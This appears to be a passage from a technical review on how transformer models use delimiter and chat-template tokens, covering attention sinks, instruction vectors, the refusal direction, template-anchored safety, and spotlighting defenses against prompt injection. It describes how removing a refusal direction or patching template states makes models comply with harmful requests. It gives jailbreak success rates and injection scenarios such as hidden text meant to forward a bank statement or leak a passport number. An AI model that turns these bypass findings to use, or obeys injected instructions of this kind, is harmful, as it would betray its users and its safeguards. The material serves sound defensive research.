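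The location of massive activations depends on the model. In Llama-2-13B and GPT-2, they appear only on the first token. In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, they also appear on several delimiters and on words with little meaning, such as "of". In Mixtral-8x7B, which is related to Mistral-7B, they appear mostly near the start of a long input.

Sun and colleagues tested what massive activations do by changing them in the layer where they first appear. In Llama-2-7B, setting them to zero reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average value left it at 68.94%. The model depends on these activations, but they contain almost no information about the particular text. The tokens that carry them add nearly the same vector to every later token, like a constant term in an equation.

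*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how a delimiter gets into this state. In many heads in the early layers, periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves, whatever text came before. This puts them in nearly the same situation as the first token, which can attend only to itself. A later step in the model then enormously amplifies a few numbers in their hidden states.

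Before each attention step, the model also rescales every hidden state **h**, which has *d* entries, to a standard length:

RMSNorm(**h**) = √*d* · **h** / ‖**h**‖

If one entry in a vector is 2,600, dividing the vector by its length shrinks an entry of 0.2 to almost zero. Attention heads therefore receive nearly identical inputs from different tokens with massive activations, even if the tokens' other entries differ. This makes it very hard for the heads to read text stored in a delimiter in this state.

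### Why sinks arise and whether models need them

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In one such task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger, and zero everywhere else. The model can't produce the zeros by making all the value vectors tiny, because it needs them at the trigger, or by making all the attention weights tiny, because they must sum to one. A one-layer model that performs the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its attention on the start token at every position other than the trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must do so at some position. Ran-Milo also showed that a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one can solve the task without a sink.

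Some heads in real models work in a similar way. One head in Gemma 7B responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) plotted the head's value vectors for an example text. The start token's vector was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest. The head can thus be active for one token and idle for the next.

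Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' hidden states could become too similar to tell apart. In one test on Gemma 7B, the researchers changed one word from "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' hidden states when they removed the start token.

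Models can do without sinks if they have another way to turn a head off. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and gave some of them a gate that could reduce a head's output directly. The gate lowered the share of heads with a sink from 46.0% to 4.5%, while perplexity barely changed, from 10.1 to 10.0. In another model, extra normalization reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but 44.7% of heads still had a sink, so a token can be a sink without having massive activations.

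A model that has already learned to use sinks may still depend on them. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) gradually shrank the value vector of the first token in Llama-3.1-8B, and perplexity rose steadily. They found that this vector tends to point away from those of other tokens, and suggest that it cancels the combined effect of many small attention weights, which would otherwise add noise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing sinks entirely made performance worse, while moderately weakening them improved it. A constant vector can be useful without carrying information about the input, so neither result shows that sinks store text.

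In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose a function between a sink and a store. They suggest that a sink appearing later in the text adds the same tag to every token that attends to it, and that later layers use the tag to recognize those tokens as a group. They proved that a small two-layer model can use these tags to average only the numbers after a separator. A separator could then mark which tokens belong together without holding a summary of them.

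The evidence from real models is weaker. In Phi-3 Medium, tokens that attended to the same sink formed clusters in layer 3, and similar clusters appeared in layer 17, but this does not show that the model used the clusters. Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of compressing the model. Methods that destroyed some of the sinks did worse when the prompt contained solved examples, but those methods also changed many other things about the model.

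### How to tell a hub from a sink

A hub and a sink can receive the same amount of attention, but they should respond differently to the following tests:

| Test | Expected result for a sink | Expected result for a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Measure its value vectors | Usually short | Long enough to affect the output |
| Compare its hidden state across texts | Nearly constant | Varies with the preceding text |
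| Replace its state with zeros | Possibly severe damage | Damage if the model needs the contents |
| Replace its state with an average | Little effect | Loss of information about the text |
| Replace its state with one from another text | Little effect | Output shifts toward the other text |

Value vectors are the weakest guide. Their direction matters as well as their length, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone accounted for 45% of the variation in how much each token after the first contributed to a layer's output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone raised this to 58% by adding vector length, and to 83% by adding direction instead. A long vector may also be the same for every text, and so carry no information about any of them.

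A hidden state that varies with the text contains information about it, but the model may not use that information. Replacing the state with zeros tests whether the model needs the token, but this can't distinguish a hub from a sink because the model may need either one just as much. The last two tests are better because they keep the state normal and change only the information it carries about the text.

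### Which evidence of storage survives

Attention maps alone cannot show which account is right, because both predict heavy attention to separators. Chen and colleagues' argument from frequency has the same weakness, since being common could equally make separators into sinks. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that punctuation in a translation model received attention in proportion to its frequency in the training data, and treated this attention as an artifact to filter out.

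Experiments that set separators to zero are also weak evidence. The periods that Chauhan and colleagues found necessary in GPT-2 could have been only attention sinks. Their swapping experiment is more convincing, because a period with a constant hidden state could not have made the DeepSeek model answer from a different puzzle.

The text reconstruction by Razzhigaev and colleagues shows that the states of punctuation marks vary with the preceding text, but it used states from all layers at once. A period could therefore yield a good reconstruction because of information in its early-layer states, even if it became an attention sink in later layers.

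Attention sinks are a less likely explanation for the experiments on solved examples. Studies by Bai and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues found that labels and template tokens were more useful when the model had first processed them together with the full examples. If these tokens had been pure sinks, their states would have been nearly the same with or without the examples.

SepLLM's advantage over keeping every fourth token is harder to interpret. Both methods kept the initial tokens, so the model always had its most important sinks. But some of the separators may also have been sinks, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from keeping those.

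The strongest evidence comes from the sentiment study by Tigges and colleagues. Swapping what heads read from the commas in their stories had an effect, which it would not have had if the commas were sinks with constant value vectors. Replacing commas with their average also made the model worse at classifying movie reviews, whereas models performed just as well when the massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied were replaced with their average.

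### Can one token be both?

A comma could be a sink in some heads and a store in others. Each head computes its own value vectors, so the same comma can have a short vector in one head and a long one in another. The weak correlation that Kobayashi and colleagues found for punctuation is consistent with this but does not prove it. To test it directly, researchers would need to swap the comma's contents one head at a time and compare each effect with the comma's attention weight in that head.

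A token's function can also change from layer to layer. Across 11 model families, *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found weaker sinks that form in the middle layers and last for varying numbers of layers. Before such a token becomes a sink, it could gather information and later tokens could read it.

Delimiters with massive activations are less able to carry information about the text. All the heads in a layer start from the same rescaled hidden state, and if that state is nearly constant, none of them can get much information from it. Sun and colleagues suggest that any meaning such a token had may already have moved to other tokens in earlier layers.

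In Llama-2-7B, this would affect only the first period or line break in the prompt. In the email example, that token would normally belong to the chat template or the developer's instructions, long before the attacker's text. The closing marker after the email could still store information about the email, including the instruction to forward the bank statement.

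## What do the tokens that close an instruction hold?

The tokens at the end of an instruction are the first that can attend to all of it, and in a chat prompt the reply begins only a few tokens later. In open models, researchers have found that these tokens hold information about which task the instruction sets and whether the model will comply. However, other tokens often hold some of the same information, and whether a reasoning model complies can still change while it writes out its reasoning.

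### Task vectors and function vectors

In 2023, two groups of researchers found that vectors from inside a model can replace the solved examples in a prompt. Hendel and colleagues gave a model a prompt with solved examples and saved the hidden state of the last token before the answer, which they called a task vector. When they copied it into the last token of a prompt with no examples, the model performed the same task on a new question. Todd and colleagues built function vectors, which combine the outputs of several attention heads and have a similar effect.

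In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) repeated the task-vector experiment on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each example consisted of a question after "Q:" and an answer after "A:", so the last token before the answer was a colon. In 12 of 14 simple tasks, such as finding a word's opposite, the colon's state worked better as a task vector when it came after more examples, so it must have combined evidence from several of them. The exceptions were two counting tasks. With 32 examples, a task vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples themselves gave.

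Li and colleagues then tried the other fixed tokens in the examples: the letters Q and A, the line break, and the colon after Q. Most of these did not reliably transfer the task, although a probe could identify the task from hidden states throughout the prompt. Because one of these tokens was a colon, the result suggests that coming just before an answer matters more than being punctuation.

### Instruction vectors

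Most prompts describe a task in words instead of giving examples. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model summarizes such an instruction before it reads the question, or works out what to do only when it has both. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and compared each base model with versions from two stages of training to follow instructions.

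Their main tasks came in pairs that shared the same questions and differed only in the instruction, so the model could not tell from the question alone which answer to give. In one pair, the model received an adjective and had to give either its comparative form or its opposite. In the other, it received an animal and had to state either its typical color or whether it could fly. They also used four tasks from an existing benchmark, including recognizing sarcasm and counting objects.

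The patching experiment had three steps:

1. Run the model on the instruction and the question, and save the hidden state of the instruction's last token at one or more layers.
2. Run it on the question alone, with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the filler's hidden state with the saved one at the same layers.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured how much the third run improved the correct answer's rank among the model's predictions, using the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top prediction and 1/10 for the tenth. The saved states, which they call instruction vectors, improved the rank, and the improvement was concentrated in particular layers. The model had processed the instruction's last token before the question, so it must have summarized the instruction in advance.

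Copying the state from one layer often had little effect, while copying from two layers together had a much larger one. In the task about flying animals, for example, layers 3 and 7 worked well as a pair but poorly alone. In general,

f(x_i ∪ x_j) ≥ f(x_i) + f(x_j)

where x_i is the state from layer *i* and *f* is the improvement it produces. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this superadditivity, and statistical tests supported it for every model and task.

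The choice of measure could produce some of this effect. Moving an answer from 100th to 10th place adds only 0.09 to its reciprocal rank, while moving it from 10th to 1st adds 0.9. Two equally strong pushes can therefore look superadditive. But the researchers saw the same pattern in the model's raw score for the answer, which does not have this problem.

A likely reason for superadditivity is that later tokens read from the instruction's last token at several layers. A patch at layer 3 restores what they read there, but by layer 7 the state may have drifted from what a real instruction would have produced. Whatever the reason, experiments that patch one layer at a time can underestimate what a token holds.

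Training to follow instructions apparently refines these vectors but does not create them. Bigoulaeva and colleagues wrote 200 rewordings of each instruction and trained a probe to identify the task from the last token. The probe was more than 98% accurate, even on the base models.

They also traced routes from each token to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models, following the tokens that each attention head attended to most. Routes from the ends of different instructions used nearly the same heads in the early layers but different heads in the later ones. They conclude that the instruction vector selects which later computations the model performs, and that only training on instructions gives it this function. The tracing changed nothing inside the model, so it supports this conclusion less directly than patching would.

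In most tasks, more of the useful routes started from the instruction's last token than from any other. The exception was a two-sentence instruction: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly ..." Most of its useful routes started from the first period. The first sentence is a usable instruction by itself, and the second only specifies the format of the answer. A prompt with several instructions may therefore contain several summaries, and the last one won't necessarily have the most influence.

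### Position or punctuation?

In all eight tasks, the instruction ended in a period or a colon, so the experiment cannot show whether the summary formed at that final token because it came last or because it was punctuation. The first period in the flying-animal task does not settle this either, since it also ends a complete sentence.

To separate the two, researchers could use an instruction such as "State, in one word, the antonym of the given adjective" and vary the ending and the token they copy:

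| Token copied | At the end of the instruction | Earlier in the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | The final period | The comma after "word" |
| Word | "Adjective", with the period deleted | "Antonym" |

Deleting the period would leave "adjective" as the last word. If position matters, "adjective" should then work about as well as the period did. If punctuation matters, much of the effect should disappear. The last word should not name the task, because its state would then carry the task without summarizing anything. The comma is a weak control in this sentence because it comes before the task is known, so the researchers would also need sentences with a comma after "antonym". They could also add an irrelevant sentence and copy its period to see whether any later punctuation mark can hold the summary or only the one that ends the instruction.

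Evidence from another setting suggests that punctuation has no general advantage. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had two models solve grade-school math problems step by step. They then copied the hidden state of one token at a time from this reasoning into the last token of a prompt that asked only for the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, states from verbs led to the correct answer 41.8% of the time, compared with 16.1% for punctuation. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 47.4% and 22.0%. Without a copied state, Qwen answered 19.8% of the problems correctly when asked only for the answer.

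The punctuation may still have held information about the problem. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that states from verbs and from the names of people and things often made the model write out its reasoning again, which led it to the answer. A period could hold just as much information without triggering more reasoning. A written solution also differs from an instruction because it has many intermediate results and no single point at which the model must act on the whole solution.

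### Pointers, progress and plans

An experiment on a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, shows in more detail what different tokens hold. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape. The model's answer came after a colon.

The researchers copied the colon's hidden state from one run into another with a different image and question. They chose the images so that each kind of information the colon might carry would lead to a different letter. Copying the state from any layer up to layer 20 almost never changed the answer. When the state came from a layer between 23 and 29, the model gave the letter at the first run's location in the second run's image. At those layers, the colon therefore held the location of a panel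 but not yet the letter. When the state came from layer 30 onward, the model gave the first run's letter.

The pointer came mainly from the word for the shape, a content word in the middle of the prompt. A group of 16 attention heads at that word matched it with the image, and another group carried the result to the colon. When the second group could read only from the shape word, the patch moved the pointer in 47.3% of cases. This fell to 9.9% when the group could read only from the question mark that closed the instruction, and to at most 0.2% for any other token.

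When several panels contained the shape, the model had to list all their letters. The comma after each letter held a record of how far along the strip the list had reached. Copying a comma's state from layer 20 into the colon before a new list made the model skip a panel in 91.0% of cases. Gandikota and colleagues found that the model rebuilds this record from the letters it has already written, so no single token holds the plan for the whole list. This model uses pointers and updates records at punctuation marks, but much of the information for these steps comes from other tokens.

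Anthropic's 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku provides an example from text alone. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, its internal state at the line break after the first line already represented words that could end the second. Suppressing one of these words made the model end the line differently. A line break can therefore hold a plan for later text as well as a summary of earlier text. But the line break comes just before the new line, so this result again doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of punctuation.

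### The refusal direction

A chat model that does not write out its reasoning usually shows in its first few words whether it will refuse a request. The information that determines this must reach the last token of the prompt, which belongs to the chat template. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that a single direction in the hidden states controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

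The calculation is simple. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) gives a version that uses the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. At each layer, the researchers average the hidden states in each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one:

r = (h̄_harmful − h̄_harmless) / ‖h̄_harmful − h̄_harmless‖

Interventions along this direction show that the model uses it, but they don't show where the information first forms. Researchers have to intervene on the earlier template tokens separately to find out whether those tokens matter too.

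### Safety decisions in the template region

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, did this in six chat models: Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They divided the end of the prompt into the user's request and the template region, the fixed tokens between the request and the reply. In Llama 3, these are the end-of-message token, the assistant's role tag and a blank line. They left out the template tokens before the request because those cannot contain information about it. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length.

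They first measured how much attention the last token gave to each region *R*, and compared the two kinds of request:

δ_R = α_R(harmful) − α_R(harmless)

Here α_R is the average total attention from the last token to region R in a given head. When the request was harmful, many heads shifted attention from the request toward the template. In one head of Llama 3 8B, attention moved from a noun in the request to the word "assistant" in the role tag. This is weak evidence by itself, because the role tag could be an attention sink and the shift could mean that more heads were idle.

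To address that problem, Leong and colleagues next took a harmful request and, in one region, replaced the value vectors that the last token read with those from a harmless request. They did not patch the other region or the last token itself. They measured the effect at the last token using a probe that distinguished harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy on average.

Replacing the template's value vectors in a small number of important heads moved the probe's score far toward compliance. Replacing the request's value vectors had much less effect, and in most of the models this held even when the researchers patched hundreds of heads. So the information that a request was harmful reached the last token mostly through the template tokens, which had gathered it from the request earlier. If the template tokens were only attention sinks, swapping their contents would have made little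 difference, so this is some of the better evidence that delimiters can be hubs.

Leong and colleagues call this reliance template-anchored safety alignment. They tested its effect on whole replies by patching the template's value vectors while the models answered harmful requests. The models complied about as often as they did under three established jailbreak methods, and sometimes more often. The increase over the jailbreaks was especially clear for the two Llama 3 models, which resisted the jailbreaks relatively well. Patching requires access to the model's internals, so a user could not do it through a chat window.

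Ordinary jailbreaks changed the same tokens, however. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers used probes to classify the hidden states of each template token as harmful or harmless. Successful jailbreaks lowered the share classified as harmful at every template position. When a jailbreak failed, the share at the last few positions started low but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of a plain harmful request. A jailbreak's success is therefore linked to the hidden states of the template tokens, but the comparison does not show which caused the other.

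They then tried to make safety less dependent on the template. A probe from the template region also worked on the tokens of the reply, so they used it to check each new token. If the token's hidden state **h** scored above a threshold λ, they added the probe's direction **d** to it with strength *c*:

**h** ← **h** + c**d**, if **h** · **d** > λ

This raised the signal for harmfulness during the reply and led the model to refuse. Leong and colleagues call it detaching safety from the template. The attack success rates fell in every case where the attack had worked at all:

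| Model | Type of jailbreak | Normal model | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompt written by hand | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Suffixes generated by a model | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompts revised by a model | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt written by hand | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Suffixes generated by a model | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Prompts revised by a model | 56.6% | 16.2% |

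"Detaching" overstates what happened, because the model's weights did not change and its original mechanism stayed in place. The method adds a second check that does not depend on a single decision at the start of the reply. Leong and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept and do not claim that all safety-trained models share the weakness. The three jailbreak methods are older than the check, so the low rates may not hold for attackers who know about it. The method may also trigger refusals of harmless requests, which these rates do not measure.

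The experiments don't establish why the template region matters so much. Its tokens are reserved or fixed, appear in the same form in every training conversation, and are the last tokens before the reply. Any of these could be the reason. A useful control would put a few neutral words after the request and compare what they hold with what the template holds.

Training and formatting seem to affect the link between templates and safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers trained small models to imitate larger ones. With the chat template, a Llama model became useful faster but lost its safety behavior faster too. This fits the idea that the behavior depends on the template tokens, although it may only mean that the model learned everything faster in that format. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*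 (2024), Lin, Brown and colleagues found that tiny changes at the end of the template made most of the eight models they tested refuse less often, but had almost no effect on Llama 2 and Llama 3. So a model can rely on what its template tokens hold without being sensitive to every change in their form.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A model's refusals don't always match its representation of which requests are harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identifies separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in the model's hidden states. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction could make a model represent a harmless instruction as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing whether the model represented the instruction as harmful.

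The signals for harmfulness and refusal are also strongest in different places. Researchers have usually measured harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the template tokens after it. *HARC* (2026) compares the directions for the two signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and reports a similar structure in five model families. In the Llama model, the directions diverged most in the late layers. *HARC* suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this divergence by suppressing refusal while the harmfulness signal remains.

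Leong and colleagues describe the probes in their template experiments as detecting harmfulness, but they calculated them in almost the same way as Arditi and colleagues calculated the refusal direction, by subtracting average hidden states at template positions. In ordinary prompts, the model refuses the harmful requests, so a probe of this kind cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. The template tokens may hold a decision to refuse more than a description of the request, which would explain why adding the probe's direction to the reply triggers refusals so effectively.

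### Where reasoning models decide

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, so they have more opportunity to change course after the prompt ends. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open models on 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, generating five chains of thought for each request and five replies from each chain. In all four models, replies that shared a chain of thought agreed with each other much more than replies that shared only the prompt, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome.

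They then examined requests for which different chains led to opposite outcomes. In a model that had learned its reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain often determined the outcome. For a request about identity theft, replies scored 0.98 for compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the first sentence treated the topic as something the model itself was trying to work out. They scored 0 when it noted that someone was asking the model about the topic. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers trained it to reason about safety rules, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

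Removing the refusal direction also increased compliance with harmful requests less reliably in these models than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is less localized in reasoning models.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) emphasize how much of a model's decision to refuse is already settled at the start of its chain of thought. They trained a probe on the hidden state of the first token in the chain of thought, in four open models including GPT-OSS-20B. The probe predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, scoring 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The text of the first token predicted almost nothing, so the information was in its hidden state.

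They also applied probes to 20 positions in the prompt, excluding the template tokens. The signal was weak for most of the user's request and rose sharply at the end, so the last words or punctuation marks of the request already carry much of the information. This does not contradict Leong and colleagues, since the template tokens could gather the information from there and pass it on.

After the first 20% of the chain of thought, further reasoning rarely changed the outcome. Turning reasoning off left the most common outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Sentences in which the model appeared to reconsider usually did not change the final reply.

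The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A probe can predict most outcomes from the prompt and still fail on borderline requests, and Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose such requests for their sentence-by-sentence experiment. Both studies found that the beginning of the reasoning matters most, at least in some models. The end of the prompt gives the model a strong initial tendency, which the chain of thought sometimes reverses.

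*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a way to strengthen that initial tendency. A separate classifier estimates how likely a safe model would be to refuse each request, and the researchers train a reasoning model to match these estimates before it starts to reason. They report that this made the model safer without harming its reasoning. The method also makes safety depend more on the end of the prompt, where Leong and colleagues see a vulnerability.

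### From refusal to prompt injection

Refusing harmful requests and ignoring injected instructions are different behaviors. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to judge what the request asks for. An injected instruction may ask for something harmless, so the model has to consider where the instruction came from. It should then still do what the user asked, rather than refuse.

A model could therefore be good at one and bad at the other. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless content, so it may not respond to a polite request to forward a file. The attack rates from the template experiments don't measure how often injections succeed, and there is no reason to expect the check on the reply to stop them. The user was the only source of requests in all of these experiments, so the results could not have shown whether template tokens record who wrote something.

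The mechanism does carry over. Template tokens can gather information from the text before them, and the reply can depend more on that information than on the original words. The same could happen with an attacker's text, and the OLMo-2 results suggest that a summary of an injected instruction might form as soon as its sentence ends. That summary might not affect the reply, though, because the user's own request will also have left one.

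Researchers could adapt the value-swapping experiment to test this with two prompts that contain the same sentence about forwarding the bank statement. The first prompt would have it in the user's request and the second in the email, so the model should act on it only in the first. Researchers would then copy the value vectors of the template tokens just before the reply from the first run into the second. If the model then forwarded the statement, those tokens must have held something that distinguishes an instruction to follow from one to ignore. If nothing changed, the distinction might lie in other tokens, or the reply might depend on several sources.

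## Why does marking untrusted text in the prompt reduce attacks?

Developers usually cannot change how a model processes a closing marker, but they can change the text they give it. In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed spotlighting, which marks or transforms untrusted text and includes an explanation of the marking in the prompt. It made attacks on 2023 models much less successful. The marks may have worked by helping those models identify where the text came from, by garbling the attacker's wording, or both. The simplest form of spotlighting has had almost no effect on attacks against recent agents.

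### Three forms of spotlighting

In the email example, the developer's software can alter the email, including the attacker's sentence about the bank statement, before the model reads it. Here is how each form of spotlighting would alter the sentence "The parcel will arrive on Thursday":

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<The parcel will arrive on Thursday>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^parcel^will^arrive^on^Thursday` |
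| Encoding | `VGhlIHBhcmNlbCB3aWxsIGFycml2ZSBvbiBUaHVyc2RheQ==` |

The email example already uses delimiting, which means putting markers around the email and adding a rule against obeying anything between them. The text of the email stays the same, so the words in the middle of a long email are far from both markers.

Datamarking replaces every space in the email with a mark, such as a caret. The system prompt explains the mark and tells the model to take no instructions from text that contains it. The attacker's sentence gets the same marks as the news about the delivery, so each word has a sign of its source next to it. An attacker could avoid the marks by writing without spaces, so Hines and colleagues recommend inserting the marks at random points between tokens.

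Encoding rewrites the whole email in a code such as base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols. In the system prompt, the developer names the code and asks the model to decode and summarize the email. The model recovers the attacker's sentence with the rest of the text, so encoding marks the instruction without hiding it. ROT13, however, which shifts each letter by 13 places, is an unsafe code because applying it twice restores the original. An attacker could send text already in ROT13, and the developer's software would turn it into plain English.

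### The results from 2024

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, using their 1,000 synthetic documents with keyword attacks. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole reply, so a summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack.

When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents without a defense, about 60% of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system prompt made little difference, but adding delimiters cut the success rate roughly in half. In a similar test, datamarking lowered the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and with text-davinci-003 it lowered the rate from 40% to 0.0%. When the models answered questions about the documents, the rates with datamarking were 8.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1.0% for GPT-4 and 0.0% for text-davinci-003. Encoding lowered the rate for GPT-3.5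 Turbo to 0.0% in summarization and 1.8% in question answering.

Hines and colleagues nevertheless advise against using delimiting alone. An attacker who learns the system prompt can include the same delimiters in the document, and better methods are just as easy to set up. They recommend at least datamarking, which did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks. They recommend encoding only for the most capable models, because GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes decoding text and did much worse on the benchmarks when the text was encoded.

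The 0.0% attack success rate for encoding came from a model that could not read encoded text reliably, so some attacks may have failed because the model decoded them incorrectly rather than because it identified their source.

These figures are mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023, the attacks all had the same simple goal, and none was designed to get around the defense. The test was also fairly easy to pass, since putting a few examples of attacks and correct responses in the system prompt lowered the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 5% without any marking. Hines and colleagues distrust that result because the examples resembled the test attacks.

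### A sign of the source, or damage to the attack?

Hines and colleagues designed spotlighting to make the source of each piece of text clearer to the model, but they say they don't clearly understand why it helps. They suggest that the marks may give untrusted text different hidden states from ordinary instructions, though they didn't examine any. They compare this separation to early telephone networks, which sent voices and control tones over the same line at different frequencies. Using different frequencies prevented accidental interference, but some callers imitated the tones to make free calls.

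The result for delimiting is the best evidence for this explanation. Delimiters leave the attacker's words intact, so damage to the text cannot have caused the drop in GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate.

Google DeepMind's experiments with its Gemini models suggest instead that marking works by damaging the text of the attack. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a variant of datamarking that inserts a special token after every eight characters of an email. With a caret in place of that token, the sentence about the parcel becomes `The parc^el will ^arrive o^n Thursd^ay`. They concluded that this variant works mainly by interrupting the tokenization of trigger phrases, the wording that makes the model carry out the attack.

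A tokenizer often has a single token for a common word such as "parcel", but it needs at least two if there is a mark in the middle. The model can usually still work out the meaning, as it can with a misspelled word. But if an attack relies on an exact sequence of tokens, the marks break that sequence.

Shi and colleagues also tested paraphrasing, in which another model rewords the untrusted text. Paraphrasing is a useful comparison because it changes the attacker's wording without marking where the text came from. In the test, a calendar event contained text meant to make Gemini 2.0 leak the user's passport number. Three automated methods generated the attacks. Beam Search produces strings of random tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP write in natural language.

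| Attack method | No defense | Paraphrasing | Spotlighting | Spotlighting, with attacks adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| TAP | 100.0% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 82.2% |

Paraphrasing did almost as well as spotlighting against Beam Search and TAP, so spotlighting may have worked against those attacks only by altering their wording. Spotlighting did much better than paraphrasing against Actor Critic, perhaps because the marks helped the model recognize where the text came from, or because they disrupted the attack's wording more than paraphrasing did.

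The last column shows results for attacks developed by testing text on a model that already had spotlighting. These results are expected if spotlighting works mainly by damaging the text, because an attacker can search for wording that survives the marks. But persuasive wording might also lead a model to disregard a sign of the text's source, so the results do not rule out the explanation that the marks work as such a sign.

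Earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 suggest that spotlighting disrupted some of the model's own work as well as the attacks. On the smaller Flash version, it cut the success rates of all three attack methods from 82–98% to 3% or less. But the model gave an empty reply to 67.8% of the Actor Critic attacks and 44.4% of the TAP attacks, compared with 7.8% and 5.6% without spotlighting. These empty replies gave the attacker nothing but also left the user without an answer. With spotlighting, the more capable Pro version gave far fewer empty replies, and 3.4% to 33.4% of the attacks succeeded. Spotlighting did not noticeably worsen either version's summaries of harmless emails.

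If the protection comes mainly from broken tokenization, its strength should depend on the language of the attack. A single character in Chinese or Japanese can carry the meaning of a whole word, so a mark after every eight characters leaves most words intact. Shi and colleagues therefore expect their variant to work poorly against attacks in those languages, even if the user's data is in English. The variant also roughly doubles the number of tokens in the untrusted text, which typically adds 100 to 200 tokens to a prompt.

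Researchers could test the two explanations separately. In one test, they could insert the marks into the email without describing them in the system prompt. If the attacks still failed, damage to the text would be enough to explain the failure. In another test, they could keep the description but insert a reserved token only between whole words, so that every word kept its usual tokens. If the attacks still failed, the marks would probably be working by indicating where the text came from.

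### How the choice of marker affects accuracy

Markers can also change how well a model reads harmless text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models a long list of paired identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them (*Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 81.0% of these questions correctly when the identifiers contained hyphens, but 10.2% when they contained ampersands.

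Tokenization partly explains why accuracy depends on the choice of delimiter. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, delimiters that split the list into more tokens gave lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.82. In Llama 2, accuracy varied even though every delimiter produced the same number of tokens.

Chen and colleagues also took documents that a model needed to answer questions and replaced the spaces in half of the sentences with a delimiter, which is the same operation as datamarking. For each model, they chose the delimiter that kept attention from concentrating at either end of the prompt. Accuracy improved in all four models they tested. Replacing spaces is therefore not harmful in itself, but the effect depends on the model and the marker.

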